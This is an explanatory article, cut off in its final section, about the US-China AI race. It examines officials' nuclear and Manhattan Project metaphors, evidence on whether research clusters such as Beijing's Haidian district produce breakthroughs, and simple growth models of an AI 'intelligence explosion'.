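# The AI race and the idea of a "nuclear explosion" in capability: whether one country could trigger it, and what the comparison does to policy

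## What officials say, and the argument behind it

The AI race is the competition among countries, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and gain the wealth and military strength people expect it to bring. Private companies do most of the building, while governments pay for research, subsidise computing, restrict chip exports, and present the companies' work as a national contest. Some officials and official newspapers borrow language from the history of nuclear weapons, likening AI to an explosion or to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

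The argument behind this language is that one country, perhaps even one district of one city, could set off a sudden leap in AI that would decide the race. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to hurry and to regard safety testing and agreements with rivals as delays.

An AI model is a program that learns from data and stores what it learns as numbers called parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, and it becomes ordinary within a year or two. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters have been published so that anyone can download and run it (the Chinese press usually calls this open-source). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Most people who use the term mean AI that matches humans across the full range of mental work, but some require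 much more.

### The "nuclear explosion" in Beijing

On 20 July 2026 Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, ran a long article on why Beijing had produced so many strong open-weight models. The occasion was Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released on the eve of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* ("How did Beijing become a source of AI innovation?", 2026) traces the success to October 2020, when more than 100 researchers from ten universities, institutes and companies began work on very large models at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the city had set up in 2018.

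The reporters write that city officials saw a huge innovative "nuclear explosion" (核爆) force building behind large AI models and approved extra money for the academy to buy compute. Eight months after starting, the team released Wudao 2.0, a model with more than a trillion parameters.

The words are the newspaper's own. The reporters quote no official who used them, and they put 核爆 in quotation marks to show that it is a figure of speech. They are also reconstructing what officials saw about six years earlier, and knowing the outcome makes it easier to credit those officials with foresight. The sentence describes an explosion of innovation. It doesn't mention a weapon or a rival country, or say that a district was about to explode. A translation that dropped the quotation marks and the date could make the phrase look like a literal description of a city's plans.

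Huang Tiejun, who now chairs the academy and is the only witness in the passage, speaks more mildly. He calls the decision precious because it let China seize the historic opportunity of the large-model boom in time. (The Chinese word for "boom", 爆发, shares a character with 核爆 but is an everyday word.) He is praising money that went to his own academy, which he already ran at the time of the decision, according to Beijing Daily's *中国AI开源模型的群体突破，为何发生在北京？* (2026), the version of the article that the paper's app carried the same morning.

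Chinese officials do not seem to talk about AI this way often. Web searches for 核爆点 ("nuclear explosion point") and 核爆级 ("on the scale of a nuclear explosion") turn up no second official example, though searching for only two phrases could miss others. The closest match is a product nickname in which "nuclear" means big. *2025WAIC全景观察* (Yang and Zheng, 2025), a report on the 2025 World AI Conference for the state-run China Securities Journal, describes crowds taking photographs beside a Huawei machine nicknamed the "compute nuclear bomb" (算力核弹). The machine links 384 processor cards so that they work like a single computer.

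In a 2018 speech quoted by zgm.cn, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that AI has a strong "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along behind it. The image suggests steady, spreading growth, which is close to the opposite of an explosion.

### A district that represents the nation

Competition, by contrast, is a common theme in Chinese official writing. The Zhongguancun Science City Administrative Committee manages a technology zone in Beijing's Haidian district, home to Peking and Tsinghua universities, and recently drafted a new package of support for AI firms. In its explanatory note, *《中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施》起草说明*, the committee writes that it is building the area to represent the nation in international competition. It also wants to "change lanes to overtake", a stock Chinese phrase for passing a leader by taking a different technical route.

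Wu (2026) reports in *海淀AI原点社区，北京国际科技创新中心建设的“东升样本”* that the government of Dongsheng, a town within Haidian, hopes to create the smartest and most innovative three square kilometres in the world. The article is about cafés, subsidised rent and school places, and does not use nuclear language.

Xi has made the national version of the claim. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for full use of the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), under which the state directs ministries, companies and universities towards one priority (Xinhua, 2025). He said that to move first and win an advantage in AI, China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and concentrate its strength on advanced chips and basic software. Xi has elsewhere called faster AI development an important way to win the initiative in global technological competition (quoted by zgm.cn).

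Xi's terms, "initiative" and "advantage", describe an ongoing contest, and he did not mention an end point. In the same session he admitted gaps in China's basic theory and core technology, asked for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, and called for better regulation. The session's official subject was both the development and the regulation of AI.

The most uncompromising statement in the Beijing Daily article comes from Tang Jie, the founder of the Beijing AI company Zhipu. He says of his company's two-year push towards AGI that failing to reach the summit is failure. The article also cites an internal letter in which Moonshot AI's management set the goal of overtaking the leading foreign developers. Both statements are about companies, and a company can finish second without its country losing anything of military importance.

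### Manhattan Projects, proposed and declared

American officials compare AI to the bomb more readily, and they usually mean the project that built it. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. In November 2024, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and listed this first among its ten key recommendations. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, but the vote covered 32 recommendations together, so it is weak evidence of how strongly each member supported this one.

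The proposal has two concrete parts, neither of which concerns safety. The government could sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue. The goal is also unclear. The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain, then say such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that matched a competent professional in every field would meet the first part of the definition but not the second.

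The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the proposal, argues that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where moving first brings an advantage. The claim covers quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI.

The chapter's recommendation fits awkwardly with its account of China. The commissioners count Project 596, the national programme that gave China its atomic bomb in 1964, as an early case of Chinese techno-nationalism, and they list the inefficiencies of state-directed innovation among China's handicaps. Then they recommend a state-directed programme modelled on an atomic bomb project. They would presumably answer that American companies would do the work under contract. That is a real difference, but it also makes the programme less like the Manhattan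 Project.

A year later President Donald Trump used the same comparison for an AI-for-science platform. In his order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump claimed that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and that the challenge requires an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Under the order, the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data, train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The department has 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

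The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science, which is not a bid for AGI. The funding did not match the comparison to the Manhattan Project either. Scientific American pointed out that Trump set no defined budget for the mission, at a time of deep cuts to federal research grants, and the order makes the work subject to whatever Congress appropriates. The order also directs officials to look for chances to collaborate with scientists abroad, whereas the Manhattan Project under General Groves limited such collaboration to a few allies.

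Administration officials also compared Genesis with the Apollo moon programme (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*), which suggests that they used "Manhattan" mainly to convey size and urgency. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) reports that Trump's allies had already prepared plans for "AI Manhattan Projects" during the 2024 campaign. It adds that the White House and many Washington Democrats were trying to present AI as the space race of a new cold war with China.

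### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

In 2026 Trump settled on a simpler claim, and his wording got shorter over the year. In early July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). At the end of July he said "Whoever wins with AI is going to win", as quoted in IANS's *AI bigger than internet, US must maintain lead over China, says Trump* (2026). By 13 September, after the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for slower development, the wording was "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump posted that version in capital letters the next day, according to the NPR story in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

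Later in September, at a White House event, Trump said a country would be either the winner or the loser, with no second place. MK.ru's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that he named no deadline and no conditions for winning.

Members of the administration and its allies in Congress have made parts of the argument. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* paraphrases Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying in March 2026 that the nation leading in AI would become the strongest military power. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

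On 4 October Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office, and the group answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton said it would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the proper federal role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

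Despite its name, the task force is a coordinating committee for AI policy. It builds no models, and Trump did not say what powers it would have. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump has applied it to the whole field. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains that an order of 29 September tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence".

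The best-known statement from a third country is older than all of these. On 1 September 2017, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. People usually quote only that line, but he went on to say that nobody should hold a monopoly in the field and that Russia, if it led, would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. That is also a nuclear comparison, but it brings to mind exported power stations rather than weapons.

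### What the nuclear comparison can mean

Speakers who compare AI to nuclear weapons may be thinking of a sudden release of energy, a crash programme, or a contest between armed rivals. Each comparison implies a different prediction about AI, and someone can accept any one of these predictions and reject the others.

Taken literally, the comparison with a nuclear explosion implies that AI progress will be slow up to a threshold and then run away. In a nuclear weapon, each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. If the lump of material is too small, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above a critical mass, the reaction multiplies and releases all its energy in about a millionth of a second. Beijing Daily used the word "explosion", but its story describes more resources producing more output, as research funding is meant to do. Officials paid for compute,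 and a hundred researchers worked for eight months to produce a large model.

That story is about a crash programme, in which a state gathers people and money around one goal and reaches it years early. The USCC proposal and the Genesis order make the same kind of claim. The claim doesn't depend on a threshold or a runaway process, but it does require a goal that the organisers can recognise. The scientists at Los Alamos had a fairly clear idea of what a bomb was and what physics it would rely on before they built one, whereas the two halves of the commissioners' definition of AGI don't agree.

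The idea of AI as a contest between armed rivals is a claim about how the technology affects relations between states. The USCC chapter uses this language throughout, and the commissioners warn that Chinese progress may "erode deterrence and stability in the Pacific". Wright's remark about military pre-eminence is a claim of the same kind. Apollo shows why this idea should be kept separate from that of a crash programme. The moon landing was a crash programme and a race with an undisputed winner, but the Soviet Union lost little besides prestige. Coming second in AI would be disappointing if AI is like Apollo, and dangerous only if it is like a weapon that a rival cannot soon match.

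### The argument in five steps

No official has laid out in one place the whole case for a national duty to race. The breakthrough argument, pieced together, runs as follows.

1. Concentration makes a breakthrough likelier. If a government gathers researchers, money and compute in one district or one programme, the next big advance will come there sooner.
2. Past some point, progress feeds on itself. Above a critical level of capability AI speeds up the work of improving AI, and each round of progress speeds up the next without further outside input.
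3. The first country to get there keeps its lead. Its rivals cannot copy, steal or rediscover the advance fast enough to catch up.
4. The lead brings dominance, in military power, in wealth, or in both.
5. A country should therefore race to be first, even at a cost to safety and to cooperation with its rivals.

The first four steps are predictions, and the argument needs all of them to be true. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. A country might still gain a lasting lead another way, such as by having far more chips, so someone can doubt these predictions and still see a reason to compete. The fifth step is a judgement about what to do. It also assumes that racing improves a country's chance of being first, and that what the country gives up by racing is worth less than what it wins.

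The speakers commit themselves to different parts.

| Speaker | Steps they state | What they omit or soften |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Daily, on the officials of 2020 | 1 | Step 2 appears only as a metaphor |
| Xi Jinping, 2025 | 1, on a national scale | Speaks of an early advantage, not a permanent one; pairs speed with safety |
| USCC, 2024 | 1 and 4, and the call to race | Step 3 only as a "first mover" advantage; no mention of a cost to safety |
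| Trump's Genesis order, 2025 | 1, and the call to race | "Dominance" is a goal, with no account of how a lead would bring it |
| Trump's remarks, 2026 | 4 and most of 5 | Takes step 3 for granted |
| Wright, 2026 | 4 | Does not say how long a lead would last |
| Johnson and Clayton, 2026 | Most of 5 | Want some safeguards as well |

Almost nobody states the fifth step in full and admits that it involves a trade-off. Trump said in July that he wanted as few guardrails as possible, though some, and none that would leave America second to China. In September he went further and suggested that winning would itself help to deal with AI's risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Clayton takes the same view. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence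 Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that he added that falling behind raises the danger from known and unknown adversaries. On this view, speed is a safety measure, so nothing has to be traded away. Trump also said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

The second step is the one that resembles a nuclear explosion. None of these officials asserts it, but much of their argument depends on it. A race in which "whoever wins, wins" must have a finish line, and the USCC at least proposes one, AGI. But if one country reaches AGI in March and another in September, the first has a six-month lead. That lead is decisive only if the leader's progress pulls far ahead of the follower's during those months, or if something else prevents the follower from catching up.

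## Does gathering researchers in one district produce breakthroughs?

The breakthrough argument starts from the idea that a government can speed up the advance that creates a lead in AI by bringing researchers, money and compute together in one place. Economists have studied the geographical part of that idea for more than a century. They call a small area with many researchers, firms and institutes in the same field a cluster, and Silicon Valley is the usual example.

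### How a cluster is supposed to work

In 1890 the English economist Alfred Marshall gave the standard account of why firms in the same trade gain from being neighbours. They can hire from a common pool of skilled people, who risk less by joining a shaky firm when other employers are nearby. The firms also keep specialist suppliers in business and share equipment that none could afford alone. Ideas spread between them through gossip and when staff change jobs, until the secrets of the trade seem to be "in the air".

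Some benefits of clustering matter less for AI than they did for Victorian cutlers. Researchers anywhere can rent compute over the internet, and they can read a paper or download an open-weight model the day it is released. Unwritten knowledge, such as which training runs failed and why, spreads less easily. It moves with people, who often change employers without changing cities. If clusters speed up AI research, the most likely reasons are the local pool of skilled people and the knowledge they share with each other.

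### What the measurements show

Good researchers move to good places, so a district full of productive people doesn't prove that the district made them productive. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tried to address this problem by following 109,846 American inventors over time and comparing each one's output in larger and smaller clusters, where a cluster is the inventors in one field in one city. He found that inventors who moved to a larger cluster produced more and better patents. The main estimate implies that doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's patenting by about 5%, and that a tenfold increase raises it by about 17%.

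He also looked at Rochester, New York, where Kodak cut much of its workforce as digital photography took over. Between 1996 and 2007, patenting by Rochester inventors outside Kodak and outside photography fell by about a fifth relative to inventors in other cities. This fits the theory, though one city's decline could have other causes.

In July 2026 the American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper, published a comment that removes much of the support for the paper's finding. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*, Wiebe (2026) reran the analysis and found two serious mistakes. One was in a test that compared inventors' output before and after a move, to check that the finding didn't just reflect rising stars moving to big clusters. The test left out the change in cluster size that came with the move. When that change is included,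 the effect disappears, although errors in the records of who moved and when could be hiding a real effect.

As another safeguard, Moretti predicted each cluster's growth from changes in other cities, which local subsidies could not have caused. But the data had not been sorted by city, so the program subtracted one city's figures from another's. After Wiebe fixed this error, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

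The finding on quality fared worse. In the appendix, Wiebe shows that Moretti's method gave enormous weight to whether a patent received any citations. With a more suitable method, doubling the size of a cluster is associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent. One possible reason is that large firms in large clusters file weak patents to use in lawsuits. Another correction strengthens the case for clusters by showing that the link between size and patenting is much stronger in the biggest ones. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe advises readers not to "update too much" on the original paper. Cluster size and patenting are still correlated, but most of the evidence that size causes the patenting does not hold up.

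*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) provides better evidence that ideas spread locally. It uses state income taxes to identify moves unrelated to how well the destination was doing. If New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, for example, some of its best inventors leave for California, whatever California's inventors are working on. Between 1977 and 2009, each additional arrival from the top 5% of inventors raised patenting among the people already there by 6%. The gain was 4% among locals who had a different employer and had never worked with the newcomer, which is about as close as anyone has come to measuring what Marshall meant by ideas in the air.

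Applying the 6% to Beijing would be a mistake. The average American commuting zone in the study produced about 86 patents a year, so one arrival meant roughly five more. But one zone took in 81 top inventors in a single year, and a compounded 6% gain for each would have multiplied its patents more than a hundredfold. That is implausible, so the effect must shrink in places that already have plenty of talent, as Haidian does.

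For Chinese policy, the closest study is Tian and Xu's *Do Place-Based Policies Promote Local Innovation and Entrepreneurship?* (2022). China opened its first national high-tech zone in Zhongguancun, in Haidian, in 1988 and had 146 of them by the end of 2016. Because the zones started in different years, Tian and Xu could compare changes in cities that got a zone with changes in cities that had none, using records from 473 cities between 1985 and 2014. Patent applications rose 36.9% more in cities with a zone, and registrations of new firms rose 12.9% more. The result held for zones chosen by the central government, and it disappeared when Tian and Xu reran the analysis with each zone's opening date moved three years earlier. Nearby cities gained as well, which suggests that the zones weren't just taking firms from their neighbours.

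These effects are much larger than Moretti's, but high-tech zones do more than bring researchers together. Firms in these cities paid lower taxes and less for land, attracted more early venture capital and spent less on administration, and the cities had more college students. Tian and Xu estimate that finance, lighter administration and talent account for 53% to 82% of the gains, which leaves at most about half for everything else, including what researchers learn from working near each other. Chinese local governments have also often paid firms to file patents, which inflates the counts.

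The effect of development zones also depends on where they are. The central government closed many zones in 2004, and *Spatial Misallocation*, a working paper on the closures, estimates that firms lost an average of 6.5% of their productivity as a result. The loss was 9.62% within 500 kilometres of the three major seaports. The paper finds no significant effect farther away, so the zones there may have been doing very little for productivity.

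### Patents and decisive discoveries

All of these studies measure ordinary output (patents, productivity and new firms), but the breakthrough argument is about one rare discovery that changes the contest. There are too few such discoveries to run a regression, so the best one can do is assume that they arrive in proportion to ordinary research. On that assumption, a discovery that would have taken ten years arrives about six months sooner if output rises by 5%, and a little under three years sooner if it rises by 36.9%. Both gains would be worth having, but they don't look like an explosion in capability.

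Clusters produce most discoveries in some fields because most of the people are there. According to Moretti, the ten largest American clusters in computer science hold 69% of the country's inventors in that field. In *Winner Takes All?*, Chattergoon and Kerr found that software patents, now about half of all American patents, are highly concentrated in tech centres, though they think invention may soon stop becoming more concentrated. The next big advance is therefore likely to come from San Francisco or Beijing, but this would be true even if the same people would have done equally well scattered across twenty cities.

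Breakthroughs can also produce clusters. Kerr (2010), in *Breakthrough Inventions and Migrating Clusters of Innovation*, located the 1% of American inventions in each technology that later patents cited most. Patenting then grew faster in the cities where those inventions happened than in similar cities without them. Some clusters therefore form around a breakthrough that has already taken place, and a government that builds a district in the hope of a breakthrough is copying the result of earlier ones.

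### What Haidian has built

Beijing's main attempt is in Haidian, where officials have created one AI district inside another. The outer district, the AI innovation zone, covers 53 square kilometres. *How smart is an AI-powered intelligent city pilot zone in Beijing?* (People's Daily Online, 2025) reports that it has 37 universities, 96 national research institutes and more than 1,900 AI firms, over 200 of them around Tsinghua University. The inner district, Dongsheng town's AI Origin Community at Wudaokou, has three square kilometres of cafés and subsidised offices. Wu counts 439 firms there and reports that the number of people passing through or lingering each day rose from about 1,200 before the renovation to more than 7,000. The organisers held over 120 salons and seminars in a year.

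The official counts are inconsistent. People's Daily (2026), in *“宇宙中心”，有个AI原点社区* ("In the 'centre of the universe' there is an AI Origin Community"), reports 37 universities, 106 national research institutions and 12,300 AI scholars within one kilometre of the community's main building. The count for the whole 53-square-kilometre zone has the same number of universities and fewer national institutions. The article's figures probably include organisations that have some connection with the area, or use a looser definition. Haidian clearly has an extraordinary number of AI researchers, but the 12,300 figure is too unreliable to base an estimate on.

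The same article gives a small example of Marshall's theory. Sun Changku, vice-president of a company that makes optical sensors for monitoring water, says the firm owes much of its success to a water-treatment company in the same building. Staff from the two firms often discuss the industry's problems, and being neighbours helped produce a better water sensor. Officials who want a leap in general AI hope that conversations like these will also produce a far larger advance.

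Funding also gives firms a reason to stay in the district. The committee that runs Zhongguancun Science City published a draft support package for AI firms for public comment. Firms that develop large models could claim back up to half of their spending on Chinese-made compute, normally to a limit of 20 million yuan (about $3 million) a year each, from a fund of 300 million yuan. Another 300 million a year would go to research on new kinds of model and other "disruptive" technology. With smaller funds for data, shared platforms, trial projects and vouchers for using Chinese models, the annual ceilings total 950 million yuan (roughly $130 million).

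A $3 million rebate could decide whether a start-up with twenty employees survives the year, but it is negligible for a company training a frontier model. The package suits a government that wants many firms, and much of its benefit would go to companies that use AI without trying to advance it.

*Market Based Innovation Policy*, a study of Chinese high-tech incubators (organisations that give start-ups space and support), finds that subsidies increase innovation by the start-ups inside. It also finds that private incubators use the money much more efficiently than state-owned ones but receive less of it in the industries that the policy favours.

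### WuDao, the best local case

The strongest evidence for Haidian is WuDao ("enlightenment"), the city-funded project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that produced a trillion-parameter model in eight months. Beijing Daily lists the young scientists who led the technical work or did much of it. They include Tang Jie of Zhipu and Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI. Others went on to ModelBest and DeepLang, two smaller language-model companies. One project trained the people behind several of China's best-known AI firms, which seems to be exactly what we would expect if the first step of the argument were right.

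The dates weaken this a little. Tang and colleagues from Tsinghua set up Zhipu in 2019, more than a year before the WuDao project began, although Beijing Daily writes as though all four companies appeared after it. WuDao may therefore have strengthened Zhipu, but it can't have created it. Yang started Moonshot in 2023, after ChatGPT had led investors to look for anyone who could build a large model.

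Timing also helps to explain the Beijing team's speed. In May 2020 OpenAI, in San Francisco, published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, showing that making such models much larger made them much more capable. The Beijing team started five months later, when it already knew that larger models worked better. Its trillion-parameter total was a smaller advance than it sounds, because the model used only some of its parameters on any given piece of text. Google had already described a model of similar size and design in January 2021. WuDao 2.0 caught up impressively fast, but it relied on a discovery made in the United States.

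Most of the researchers already worked in Beijing, at universities and institutes within a short drive of each other, so the academy could assemble a team without asking anyone to move. That probably saved months. But they had worked near each other for years without building anything of the kind. The academy changed that by persuading ten employers to lend their people to one project, which it could do because the city had left it free to choose its own research and decide how to spend its budget. The extra compute mattered at least as much, because a hundred researchers could not have built a large model without machines.

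Some of the expertise in Haidian in 2020 also came from Chinese students who had trained abroad and returned home. Yang, for example, studied at Tsinghua and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

Nobody can say how much of this would have happened if Beijing had turned down the request for money. The most plausible benefit is that WuDao gave a group of young researchers experience with very large models two years before ChatGPT made that experience valuable. They took it to companies that needed several more years to become leaders in the field. This is a strong argument for funding ambitious research early, but it is weaker support for the nuclear metaphor, because the results took about five years and came through several separate companies.

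### Advances from other places

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models startled American investors in January 2025, comes from Hangzhou, more than 1,000 kilometres south of Beijing. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from a hedge fund he also ran, which had already bought thousands of advanced Nvidia chips for its own research. No district government planned this. But Hangzhou is a large city with Alibaba and Zhejiang University, where Liang studied, and DeepSeek also has an office in Beijing and hires graduates of Peking and Tsinghua universities. The case is strong evidence against the idea that breakthroughs depend on one particular district, but only weak evidence against the value of clusters in general.

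Wuhan, some 700 miles from Beijing, has taken a different approach. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes two state-backed efforts in the city's East Lake development zone. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a platform to spread AI through local industry. In November 2022 a group led by Peking University set up an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people meant to help officials test policies and manage the city.

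The scientists behind the simulator think that AI has to learn by acting in an environment, real or simulated, with goals built in from the start. They don't expect to reach AGI by training ever larger models on text. Their chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, calls this approach "small data, big tasks". If he is right, the next breakthrough could come from an approach most of Haidian's start-ups are ignoring. Little has come of it so far. The simulator tracks the flow of crowds through a city, which is a long way from general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues also rely mainly on announcements by the institutes and local officials.

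The Wuhan case also complicates the idea of a self-contained cluster. Beijing organisations lead both efforts, and Zhu founded an AGI institute in Beijing. Hannas and colleagues describe a division of labour in which scientists around the capital work on the algorithms and Wuhan deploys working systems, so ideas evidently transfer between the two cities.

In *The network advantage*, Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 26 Chinese provinces and provincial-level cities between 2006 and 2020. AI patenting rose in regions whose scientists wrote papers with scientists elsewhere. Almost all of the gain went to regions where private companies did most of the research and development, so a region needs firms that can use what its scientists learn, but it doesn't need the original researchers nearby.

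The computers are even farther away. Under a national plan called "east data, west compute", China sends data from its rich coastal regions to data centres inland, where land and power are cheaper. Wuhan expected its computing centres to reach a combined 30 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), which local media called the largest concentration in any Chinese city. American companies also put data centres far from their researchers. OpenAI's researchers work mostly in San Francisco, while one of its main data-centre sites is in Abilene, Texas. Researchers in Haidian don't need to be near the processors they use, and a city can host data centres without having a research district.

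### Where the Manhattan Project did its work

Supporters of a national AI programme often have Los Alamos in mind, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the first atomic bombs. It is the best historical example of gathering researchers in one place to produce a breakthrough. In the summer of 1944 the team learned that its simplest design would not work with plutonium. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks around a much harder design, which the scientists tested successfully the following July. A scattered group working by letter could hardly have done that.

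But Los Alamos took only about 4% of the roughly $1.9 billion the project had cost by the end of 1945. More than 60% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where vast plants separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. About a fifth went to Hanford in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium. The workforce peaked at around 125,000 in 1944, and most of them were building or running the plants at these two sites.

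The basic discovery was made in Berlin, not at any of the three sites, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, a few months before Los Alamos opened. General Groves, the army engineer in charge, wanted his sites remote and kept most workers from knowing what the others were doing, which is nearly the opposite of the free spread of ideas that Marshall described. He also paid for several ways of making bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would work.

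Anyone who copies the Manhattan Project can therefore expect to spend most of the money on chips, data centres and power stations, the AI equivalent of Oak Ridge, and less on a district for researchers.

### Cities bidding for the same firms

Haidian's officials are more immediately worried about losing to Shenzhen than to the United States. In a note on a proposed rent scheme, they write that promising AI start-ups are small and sensitive to rent, that more of them are leaving the crowded south of the district, and that Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Suzhou have begun cutting rents for such firms. They also admit that offices in the north of Haidian are hard to fill. They propose a new AI community there of at least 60,000 square metres, with up to 130 million yuan of support.

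The rent terms favor spin-offs and newcomers. The best spin-offs from universities and research institutes would pay no rent for three years. A firm new to the area would get two years free and a third at half rent, while a firm already in Haidian would get one year free and one at half rent. If a start-up moves from Hangzhou to take the offer, Haidian gains a firm, but China as a whole benefits only if the firm works better in Haidian.

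People's Daily's *31个省份将差异化推进人工智能发展* (2026) ("31 provinces will develop AI in different ways") counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the new five-year plans of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments. Twenty-three of the governments promise to build or rearrange computing infrastructure, and 17 promise to concentrate on models and algorithms. Some of the plans follow local strengths. Anhui will link AI to its electric-car industry, and Ningxia will build a dataset on wine.

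Zhang Kailin, a deputy director of the high-tech department at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central planning agency, told the newspaper that each region should choose priorities that suit its own resources, and that the country must firmly avoid disorderly competition and everyone rushing in at once. This advice is hard to reconcile with a policy of gathering everything in one place, and local officials have reasons to ignore it. A mayor who holds back gets no credit for the money this saves the country, and may lose the city's best start-ups to places that offer free rent.

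## Could AI capability pass a critical point and take off?

The second step of the breakthrough argument is that past a critical point, AI progress feeds on itself. Gathering researchers in one place may bring the next advance forward by some months. That lead would matter much more if AI had begun to improve itself, because when progress is faster, the same number of months means a wider gap in capability. The idea of a critical point comes from nuclear physics, where "critical" has an exact meaning.

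### What makes a chain reaction explode

Each uranium-235 nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of those neutrons that split another nucleus. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction runs at a constant rate, as in a power station, and if k is above 1, it grows.

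At k = 2, one fission leads to two, then four, and after eighty generations to about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, each generation takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second. The last ten generations release 99.9% of the energy.

A k above 1 doesn't have to mean an explosion, though. Fermi's reactor in Chicago reached a k of only about 1.0006. Its output doubled roughly every two minutes, and his team stopped it after a few minutes by pushing the control rods back in. Crossing the critical point settles only that the reaction will grow. Its speed depends on how far k is above 1 and on how long a generation takes. (In a reactor a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late, which slows everything down.)

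### From Good's machine to a growth equation

The British mathematician I. J. Good applied the idea to machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task could also outdo them at designing machines. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

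Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine may find the next improvement twice as hard as the last. The sequence can then die out, like a reaction with k below 1. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, turned the argument into a question about returns, asking how much more intelligence a machine gains when it uses its extra intelligence to improve itself. Economists already had equations for this because they had long asked whether research gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

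Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI does on a given stock of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become. If β is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast each time software gets twice as good.

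With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R rises in step with S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The table uses a β of 1 and an assumed six months for the first doubling of efficiency.

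| Doubling | Time with λ = 1.2 | Time with λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 14 months |
| Tenth | 1.7 months | 39 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 15 years |

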